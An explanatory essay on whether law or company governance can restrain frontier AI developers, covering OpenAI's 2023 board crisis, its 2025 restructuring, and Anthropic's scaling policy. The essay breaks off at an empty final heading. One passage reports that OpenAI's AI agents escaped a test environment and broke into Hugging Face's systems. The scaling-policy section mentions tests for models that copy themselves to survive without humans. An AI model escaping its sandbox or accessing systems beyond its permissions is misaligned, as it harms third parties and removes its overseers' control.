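# Legal restrictions on frontier AI work as an alternative to company governance

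## What company rules and laws can each bind

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The few companies that train these systems are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of these three has made its own rules about matters such as when to test a model, when to hold one back and who can dismiss the chief executive. Such rules are part of company governance, which covers the charter, the powers of the board, the ownership structure, contracts and safety policies. Legal restrictions are made by a legislature or an agency and enforced by courts and agencies, and they normally bind a company whether or not it agrees.

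Some critics of self-regulation argue that boards, charters and safety policies cannot reliably bind the people who build frontier AI, and that only law backed by a state can. Others answer that governments are slow, that industries capture their regulators and that most of the experts work at the companies. The debate intensified in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Much of the debate concerns familiar harms such as fraud and cyberattacks. Part of it concerns superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, which some researchers expect will be impossible to control.

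### How a company restrains itself

A charter sets out what a company is for. OpenAI started as a nonprofit with a public purpose in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and against a public benefit named in the charter. Directors and stockholders together can amend such a charter, and while it stands, hardly anyone can enforce the public part of it. The Harvard Law Review's chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains why. The outsiders whose interests the directors must weigh have no right to sue. Stockholders can sue, but courts defer to the directors' business judgment. In a nonprofit like the original OpenAI, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can go to court.

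The board appoints and dismisses the executives, so it matters who picks the board. In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders do. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that carry the right to elect three of the five directors, starting eight months after the company has raised $6 billion. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect each other. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company itself and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the trust. *Amoral Drift* finds this arrangement curious, since stockholders have a reason to sue trustees who cost the company money but no obvious reason to sue trustees who allow a profitable but unsafe strategy. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when the chapter appeared, so outsiders could not check who may amend it.

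Employment contracts bind individuals, but the employer drafts them and can drop a term whenever it likes. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave up his equity so that the company's exit agreement would not bind him. Sam Altman later conceded that company documents had allowed OpenAI to claw back vested equity, but said it had never done so. Such a contract protects the company against its former staff but does not oblige it to do anything about safety.

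A developer's safety policy lists the tests it will run and the results that would make it delay or stop. Executives write the policy, often with the board's approval, and the same people can rewrite it. Unless a statute gives it force, the policy is a voluntary commitment that no court or agency can enforce as such.

### The argument in four premises

1. The people who hold a company rule can amend it.
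2. Staff can leave and take their knowledge along.
3. A firm that stops alone loses customers, capital and staff to the rivals that go on.
4. A law covers every firm in its territory, and those it binds cannot waive it.

So when restraint becomes expensive, a company rule will tend to give way where a law would hold.

Whether a company's own rules last depends on who has the power to change them. OpenAI and Anthropic both built defences against shareholders, but *Amoral Drift* argues that they defended themselves against the wrong people. Both had paid scarce researchers and large suppliers partly in equity. An employee or cloud provider with a big stake wants profit as much as any shareholder does, and can also cripple the company by leaving. The chapter calls such people and firms "superstakeholders". OpenAI's employees had a strong financial incentive, since the price at which they sold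 shares in February 2024 implied a value of $80 billion for the company, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter considers some remedies. A company could grant shares that vest only if it meets safety goals, or issue debt that turns into equity if the founders abandon the mission. But someone has to measure safety, equity typically vests in about three years while the risk may take decades to appear, and few investors want to buy the debt.

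A company's governance rules don't bind staff who leave, as Tallarita (2023) points out in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, published weeks after the crisis at OpenAI. Microsoft, a large investor with no formal say in OpenAI, could hire Altman and his colleagues. *What Corporate Governance for AI?* (Gatti, 2024), a review of the article for Jotwell, quotes its statement that talent and knowledge can be "acquired and redeployed free from these constraints". Contracts do little to prevent this, at least in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids most agreements that would keep an employee from joining a competitor.

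The premise has a limit, though, because researchers who leave a company take their know-how but not its data centre. The threat by OpenAI staff to move to Microsoft was credible because Microsoft had the computers as well as the money. Staff can also leave a company that is under a legal restriction, but their next employer in the same country will be under it too.

Investors supply much of the competitive pressure. According to Gatti's summary, Tallarita argues that a company bound by a perfect contract not to put profit first would raise less capital than rivals that stayed vague about whether profit came first, and would therefore fall behind.

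Defenders of legal restrictions tend to overstate how firmly laws bind. Legislatures repeal statutes, companies lobby for repeal, and prosecutors decide whom to charge. In the United States, Congress can also displace a state law with a federal one (preemption). A law also applies only within the borders of the jurisdiction that passed it. However, more people have to agree to remove a law than to remove a company rule, and most of them do not own shares in the company.

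### Two firms and a penalty

A small game illustrates the premise about competition. Two firms each decide whether to pause or continue. The first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B pauses | Firm B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm A continues | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B pauses, Firm A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by continuing. If Firm B continues, Firm A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Firm A therefore does better by continuing, whatever Firm B does, and the same is true of Firm B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

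Suppose a law imposes an expected penalty *f* on any firm that continues. Continuing is then worth 5 − *f* if the rival pauses and 1 − *f* if the rival continues. Pausing is worth 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it is better when *f* > 2 in the first case and when *f* > 1 in the second. If the expected penalty is above 2, each firm pauses without having to guess what the other will do.

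A penalty between those two values leads one firm to continue and the other to pause. At 1.5, a firm that continues alone still gets 3.5, which is more than 3, but if both continue, each gets −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from pausing. These are expected penalties, so if the authorities catch one violation in ten, the fine itself has to exceed 20.

A firm that imposes the penalty on itself changes only its own payoffs, while a law changes both firms' payoffs. Suppose Firm A posts a bond worth 3 and forfeits it if it continues. Firm A will now pause, Firm B will see this and continue, and Firm A will end up with 0. The firms can avoid this with a conditional promise, under which each binds itself only if the other does. Repetition also helps. If the firms choose again every year, and each threatens to continue for good once the other has broken the pause, a firm that cheats gets 5 once and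 1 a year afterwards instead of 3 a year. Pausing is then at least as good as cheating for any firm that values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. This is a decent argument for voluntary coordination, but it requires that the firms can see each other cheat and that a one-year lead is not decisive.

These payoffs assume that both firms would rather pause together than race. A firm that thinks the danger is small might value racing at 4 and pausing at 3. The law would then override that firm's judgment for the sake of everyone else, rather than help it reach an outcome it prefers. And if a third firm operates in a country without the penalty, it becomes the only one to continue, and the payoffs of the two that obey the law fall from 3 towards 0.

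### The strong claim and the weak one

The weak claim is that society needs law as well as company governance. The strong claim is that only law can prevent the harm, so what companies do by themselves hardly matters.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026), who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, makes the strong claim that only law can prevent extinction. He wrote the essay in April, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and much of it argues against such violence. In his view, neither lone attackers nor well-meaning executives can prevent extinction. He describes law as force that people can predict and avoid, because it comes from a few known sources whose rules they can learn. For example, people who pay their taxes know that nobody will come for them with a gun.

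He argues for law because he believes that a superintelligence would kill everyone, that nobody yet knows how to control one, and that there may be no second attempt. On those assumptions, partial success is worth almost nothing. Closing one coal-fired power station reduces carbon dioxide emissions a little, but he writes that shutting down 5% of AI research would make everyone die slightly later rather than save 5% of people. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, the company he runs, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed its AI research, the researchers would go elsewhere. If a government ruined one developer, the others would buy its chips.

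The same reasoning counts against national law. When politicians asked him about their proposal for a national ban on new data centres, he replied that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. He wants a treaty that gathers the specialised chips for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If diplomacy failed, the signatories would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons. Critics say that this would require a worldwide tyranny. He answers that controls on nuclear weapons slowed their spread for decades without supervising anyone's daily life, and that very few people can spend billions on smuggled chips.

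The strong claim does not seem to hold if one doubts the premise. If more care means less harm, as it plausibly does with fraud or cyberattacks, then one careful company is worth having. Even on Yudkowsky's own assumptions, a pause by one firm gains a little time, which is useful while governments negotiate. His picture of law is also an ideal, as he acknowledges. One reader commented under the essay that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but that actual states often fail to provide it.

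Tallarita nearly accepts the strong claim for catastrophic risk. Company governance deals with unforeseen events by giving somebody the right to decide what to do. He argues that this right is useless if the AI has become uncontrollable and nobody can switch it off. Gatti quotes him as proposing "extraordinary legal controls" like those for nuclear proliferation and biohazards. But Tallarita also thinks that good company governance can help during a transitional phase. In *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'*, the trade magazine Board Agenda (2023) reports that he advises companies to appoint directors who see the risks differently from AI developers, and to try to make safety profitable.

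Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, argued in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (*AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, 2024). They wrote that if any company could have governed itself, OpenAI could. They know the case from inside, but it is one case, and they were parties to it. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, rejected their account of events. Toner and McCauley asked for effective regulation, which is the weak claim, and did not expect regulation to go well automatically. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) quotes their warnings about rules that burden small companies and "moats" that shield the early movers.

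OpenAI now accepts the weak claim, at least in writing. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* leaves the final decision on rules and safeguards to democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone". OpenAI and its former critics agree on that much, so most of the remaining disagreement is about what kind of law there should be.

### Private governance and the objections to regulators

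Dean Ball made the most developed case against a central government regulator while he was at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a legislature set up a commission to license private standard-setting bodies. A developer may apply for a certificate from the body of its choice, which audits the developer once a year. In return, if a customer misuses the developer's model and harms someone, the victim cannot sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates victims of wrongful acts. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the body withdraws the certificate.

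To stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, the commission can revoke that certifier's licence, which immediately ends protection for every developer it has certified. Even a careful company that expects no trouble of its own therefore has a reason to avoid a lax certifier.

Ball describes the public commission as the source of all the private bodies' authority, so his scheme is not self-governance in the sense that Toner and McCauley attack. But developers opt in, so the premise that nobody can waive the rule fails. In the two-firm game, a reward above 2 for pausing would work as well as a penalty above 2 for continuing. Here the reward is protection from lawsuits, which is worth only what a company expects those lawsuits to cost. Ball does not intend his scheme to stop a race. He thinks absolute control over AI development is unachievable and aims for "a modicum of order".

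LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. The threat of revoking a certifier's licence partly answers this objection, but it seems weaker when there are few developers, because a private body with one or two large clients can hardly afford to lose one. LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance, under which an insurer that assesses risk badly loses its own money. Versions of the certification model have still become law. In 2026, Connecticut created a pilot under which a state department may approve up to five such organisations, though their certificates help a company in court without fully shielding it. Ball himself has since joined OpenAI to work on frontier policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*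 (2026).

Ball's objections to a central regulator deserve an answer whatever one thinks of his alternative. One is capture, in which regulators come to defer to the companies they oversee because they know less than those companies do, often without any corruption. A less familiar objection is that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would all lobby a general AI regulator to slow products that compete with them. Both risks are real, but the risk of capture by industry doesn't justify company governance, since a company has full influence over a safety policy it writes itself and only partial influence over a captured regulator. Capture can still make law worse than no law if the resulting rules keep out competitors without reducing the danger. The sensible response is to give the regulator a narrow mandate with little discretion, as Ball does for his own commission by denying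 it broad power to make rules.

Ball makes a stronger case that government is slow. Lawmakers often identify frontier AI by a compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 training operations, above which a rule applies. Ball notes that many such thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, whose abilities owed much to additional training after the main run. He proposes regulating the firm, with all its models and practices, instead of the single model. Agencies also lag in adopting technology, and Congress may underfund them even when both parties support their work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips with too little money and outdated computer systems.

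When an agency lacks capacity, the effect of a law depends largely on what happens if the agency does nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, must evaluate each frontier model before release. The center cannot block a release, and if it misses the deadline, the developer may go ahead, so the safeguard depends on the agency having enough staff. Licensing reverses the default. An activity stays illegal until an authority approves it, so a slow agency delays the company. Harmless products are delayed too, and the pressure on the agency to approve them grows. A company, by contrast, can change its own policy overnight, which helps when the technology shifts but is also what critics object to.

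A third reply to the advocates of law is that company rules and laws can work together. *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, by Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for private verification, cites the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to non-public information verify developers' safety claims. A statute can also require a developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, which makes breaking the policy illegal. The company then supplies technical detail that no legislature could write. But if the company is still free to amend the policy, the law does not hold it to its original commitments.

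The complementary view seems right for harms that partial care can reduce, and it refutes the strong claim. It does not apply to Yudkowsky's case, where one uncontrolled developer anywhere is enough to cause the harm.

### Legal instruments by whom they bind

Most AI laws address companies. The premise about departing staff suggests a reason to address individuals too, as other fields of law do. A personal restriction is a legal rule for individuals, such as a licence to practise, a bar on certain work or a criminal penalty. Some export rules, for example, apply to any "US person", which chiefly means a US citizen, permanent resident or US company, wherever located, and anyone in the United States. Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so a conversation in a laboratory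 can require a licence.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it does | Effect when a researcher changes employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer duties | Company | Requires testing, publication or incident reports | Ends for the old firm's work; the new firm has duties only if the law covers it |
| Licensing | Usually the company | Makes an activity illegal without prior approval | The new employer needs its own approval |
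| Prohibition | Whomever the statute names | Makes an activity illegal, with no approval available | The activity stays illegal at any employer the law covers |
| Personal licence | Individual | Allows only licence holders to practise, as in medicine | Follows the person within the territory |
| Bar on certain work | Individual | Forbids help to particular projects, countries or buyers | Follows the person, sometimes abroad |
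| Criminal liability | Individual, company or both | Threatens prison or a fine | Follows the person |
| Debarment | Individual under a legal order | Excludes the person from an industry for a period | Follows the person until the period ends |
| Protection for staff who report | Employer | Forbids retaliation against an employee who reports a danger or a breach | Depends on whether the law covers former staff |

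## OpenAI's board and the staff who threatened to leave, November 2023

The best-known test of company governance at a frontier developer came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal right to do so. Five days later he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

### The structure on paper

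OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI capped what investors and employees could earn from the subsidiary, with a limit of 100 times the investment for the first round (OpenAI, 2019). Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees also signed agreements that the subsidiary's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a published set of principles for building AI that benefits everyone, came before their financial stake. Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

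The nonprofit had no shareholders, so its directors owed their duty to its charitable purpose and no investor could vote them out. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on the board, according to The Fletcher School. The cap on investors' returns was a weaker constraint than the voting rules. *Amoral Drift* puts 100 times Microsoft's investment at $1.3 trillion, so OpenAI would have to become one of the largest companies in the world before the cap reduced Microsoft's returns.

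### Five days

On Friday 17 November the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board. The other three were the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. The board met without Brockman and dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no example. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay as president. He resigned the same day.

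*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts what followed. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. According to Brockman, she was the only manager who had known of the dismissal in advance. By Saturday the press was reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch.

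On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab there. That day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter to the board, threatening to resign and move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

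Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not at first rejoin the board. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo, who kept his seat.

### What defeated the board

The directors agreed to reinstate Altman because they would otherwise have been left governing a company with almost no staff. No court or regulator overruled them, and Microsoft had no vote.

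The staff had a lot of money at stake. After the dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy shares from employees, and some considered valuing the company's equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift*. The threat to leave was also self-reinforcing, because an employee who expected most colleagues to go had little reason to stay behind with worthless shares. Signing carried almost no risk once Microsoft had promised everyone a job. Still, it is only an inference that people signed for the money. The signatories wrote that the board had undermined OpenAI's mission, and some of them presumably believed it.

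OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Observers believe a substantial part of Microsoft's investment was credits for its cloud service. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. So even if the staff had stayed, the board could hardly have carried on against Microsoft's wishes.

Microsoft's job offer probably weakened the board's position the most. Skilled AI researchers could find work easily, but without the offer they would have scattered among several rivals, each with its own managers and models. Microsoft could hire the whole team, including its leaders.

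### Why a contract could not have held the staff

In some American states, an employer could have prepared for this with a non-compete clause, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for a year or two after leaving. In California the clause would have been void under section 16600, a rule that dates from 1872. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to add one for narrow restraints. Since January 2024, an employer breaks the law merely by putting such a clause in a contract, and the clause is void even if the employee signed it in another state.

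American courts also do not order employees to keep working. Trade secret law forbids departing employees from taking confidential material, but it lets them use their general skills, and the former employer has to prove that they took something, which can be difficult. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of stealing data centre secrets by hiring xAI staff. A court has dismissed the case twice and xAI has appealed, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Trade secret law would have been an especially weak barrier in November 2023 because Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology.

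A promise by Microsoft not to hire OpenAI's staff might have helped more than any promise by the staff. Courts are suspicious of such agreements under competition law, though they sometimes accept one that supports a genuine collaboration. Even if Microsoft had made a valid promise, the staff could have gone to Google.

Allowing non-competes in California would not obviously improve safety. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers who think their employer is reckless are likewise free to leave for a more careful one. But section 16600 limits only contracts and protects only lawful work, so if the legislature made some kind of AI research illegal, the section would not protect a researcher who moved to another company to do it.

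### Did the board simply do it badly?

A simpler explanation is that the directors bungled the dismissal. They gave one reason, so vague that employees could not tell whether Altman had misled the board about a safety test or about a private investment. They surprised their largest investor and almost all of their managers, and went through two interim chief executives in three days. *Amoral Drift* accepts that the board may have misread the situation, since it was removed from the staff's daily life and had no shareholders to warn it. On this view, a board that had prepared its evidence, Altman's successor and its main supplier might have won, and the case shows little about governance in general.

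The board's stated complaint was about candour, so the crisis did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous project. It is unclear how far safety was the issue. One source cited by Fan and Nguyen traced the conflict to a split between those who favoured commercial products and those who favoured the nonprofit mission. The employees who signed the letter rejected the charge that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. Toner later said the board's aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

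But better execution would have helped the board mainly by winning over the staff and Microsoft. A board that can act only with their agreement has influence rather than control. That agreement is hardest to get when a decision would cost the staff a lot of money, as a long halt to a profitable model might. OpenAI's 2026 pauses are a weaker test of the board's control because management wanted them.

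The events of November 2023 show that a board can have complete legal control and still be unable to use it. They don't fully settle which of the two explanations is right, because this board would have lost under either one. A case in which a board explained itself well and still lost would be better evidence, but none has yet occurred at a frontier developer.

Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. Such a law would stop a company from abolishing an inconvenient committee, but the committee's members would still face the same pressure from staff and suppliers.

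### The 2025 conversion

OpenAI still needed capital, and investors disliked the cap on their returns. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional for-profit company. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California stood in the way of OpenAI's recapitalization. Both supervise charities in their states, and OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and charitable assets in California. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies in this case as "all of humanity".

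OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, an outside coalition that opposed the plan argued that control over AGI was so important to this purpose that the directors would breach their legal duty by giving it up.

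In 2025, after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, but it still dropped the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI said the cap had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many.

The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and investors held the other 47%.

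Both attorneys general set conditions for not objecting. California recorded its conditions in a signed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Subject | What OpenAI accepted | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of directors | The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them | Most Foundation directors also sit on the Group's board |
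| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' money | The memorandum does not define a safety or security issue |
| Releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow | The committee decides; neither state gains a power to halt a release |
| Changes of control or mission | The Foundation tells California at least 21 days before it consents | This is notice, not a veto, though the state can go to court |
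| Supervision | Senior managers are available to meet California's officials every quarter | The officials depend largely on what OpenAI tells them |

OpenAI could drop an ordinary safety policy on its own, but it needs the attorney general's written consent to end the memorandum, and a San Francisco court decides any dispute about it. This only partly limits OpenAI's freedom to rewrite its own rules, because the Foundation's control rests on a special class of shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up.

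The overlap between the two boards is another weakness. Both states required at least two Foundation directors to be off the Group's board within a year. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the first. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would observe the Group's board without a vote. That seems to meet Delaware's condition, but California's memorandum asks for a "current" Foundation director, which might mean someone already on the board in October 2025. By these accounts, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also govern the business they are supposed to oversee.

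Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but the attempt failed. Christiano (2026) is more hopeful about what a director can do. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he writes that the AI industry is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He also wants outsiders to judge developers by verifiable behaviour.

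None of the conditions deals with what defeated the board in 2023. The staff can still leave, and the returns on their shares are no longer capped, so they have more to lose from a decision that hurts profits. OpenAI is freer to choose its suppliers, since Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing. But OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025).

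### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, tried to enforce its purpose himself by suing OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. He accused them of turning a charity into a business for private gain. A federal trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely.

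Musk's claims were too late if the alleged harm had occurred before August 2021 for one claim, November 2021 for another and August 2022 for a third. The jury never reached the merits, as Fortune (2026) points out, so OpenAI's lawyer was wrong to say afterwards that it had found Musk's stories to be untrue. Whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose remains undecided, and Musk promised to appeal. The case shows that private enforcement depends heavily on a willing plaintiff who sues in time.

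### Charity law as a legal restriction

Charity law is fully a state-backed restriction because it rests on statute, a public official enforces it, and the directors cannot waive it. It also affected OpenAI, which abandoned its first restructuring plan after two attorneys general objected. In Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025), Delaware Attorney General Jennings said she would sue if she had to.

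Charity law is nevertheless a poor tool for controlling dangerous AI. It can hold directors to the charity's purpose and protect charitable assets, but "benefits all of humanity" does not specify when to stop a training run. OpenAI's directors could argue that humanity is better off if a careful company stays ahead, and a judge would find that hard to refute. In November 2023 they could also have said that they took Altman back to save the charity from collapse.

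It also reaches very few people, binding the Foundation and its directors and, through them, the Group. A researcher who moves to Microsoft is no longer covered. Anthropic and xAI were never charities, so their directors have no such duty. OpenAI is subject to it only because its founders chose to start a nonprofit in 2015, and a new developer can avoid it by not starting as one. In the two-firm game, that amounts to a penalty on one firm.

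When California sued OpenAI, the reported claims came from other branches of law. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The safety committee's power to halt a release was of little use there, because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

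The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that the suit names both the Foundation and the Group. No court has yet tested the allegations. The laws the suit relies on apply to businesses in California whether or not they began as charities, so Bonta could bring similar claims against OpenAI's rivals there. But these laws do not require a developer to get approval before training or testing a model, and the state sued four months after the attack.

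## Safety pledges and pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's directors could replace the CEO, Sam Altman, but they had no rule about when to stop a project. Anthropic had published such a rule, its Responsible Scaling Policy, two months before they dismissed him. In it, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop making its models more powerful, or to delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their work, although no law required it.

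### How the 2023 pledge worked

Anthropic modelled the policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, paired a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. ASL-2 covered Claude 2 and similar models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help anyone much. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tests of whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

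Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security strong enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic could release the model only after leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Nobody can test a model continuously during training, so Anthropic planned a safety margin. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the amount of training computation adjusted for better methods. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin, and Anthropic would repeat them after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly avoided a warning would therefore still be below four times the warning level at the next test, while the danger would begin at about six times that level. If the tests gave a warning and the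 next safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop training until it had put them in place or shown that the tests were too cautious. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

An exception let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments, in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

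Anthropic amended the details several times before it changed the pledge itself. In October 2024 it reported the first year's lapses, which are still listed on its page of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed around the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin because nobody could yet estimate it with confidence.

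In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level before training models of the level below. In May 2025 it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. Anthropic published a plausible reason for each change, but each relaxed a duty, and these two came within about two months of when the duty would have applied.

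### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its board has to approve changes to the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the directors. The Trust's right to elect directors was to grow in stages from one seat to a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become the majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, who can also remove directors. None has a financial stake in the company.

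In principle, people without shares can use Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors who will vote down a weaker safety policy. Outsiders doubt that stockholders would let them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. It criticizes Anthropic for never publicly showing that the Trust could do something stockholders dislike.

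A reader who later reviewed *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a 2023 LessWrong post, thinks Anthropic's board could dismiss the chief executive and win in court even if it openly expected stockholders to lose heavily, provided it had considered their interests through a reasonable process. The reviewer still doubts that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust will be a meaningful check in practice. OpenAI's experience in 2023 supports that doubt, since its staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, and Anthropic's staff could do the same.

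### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

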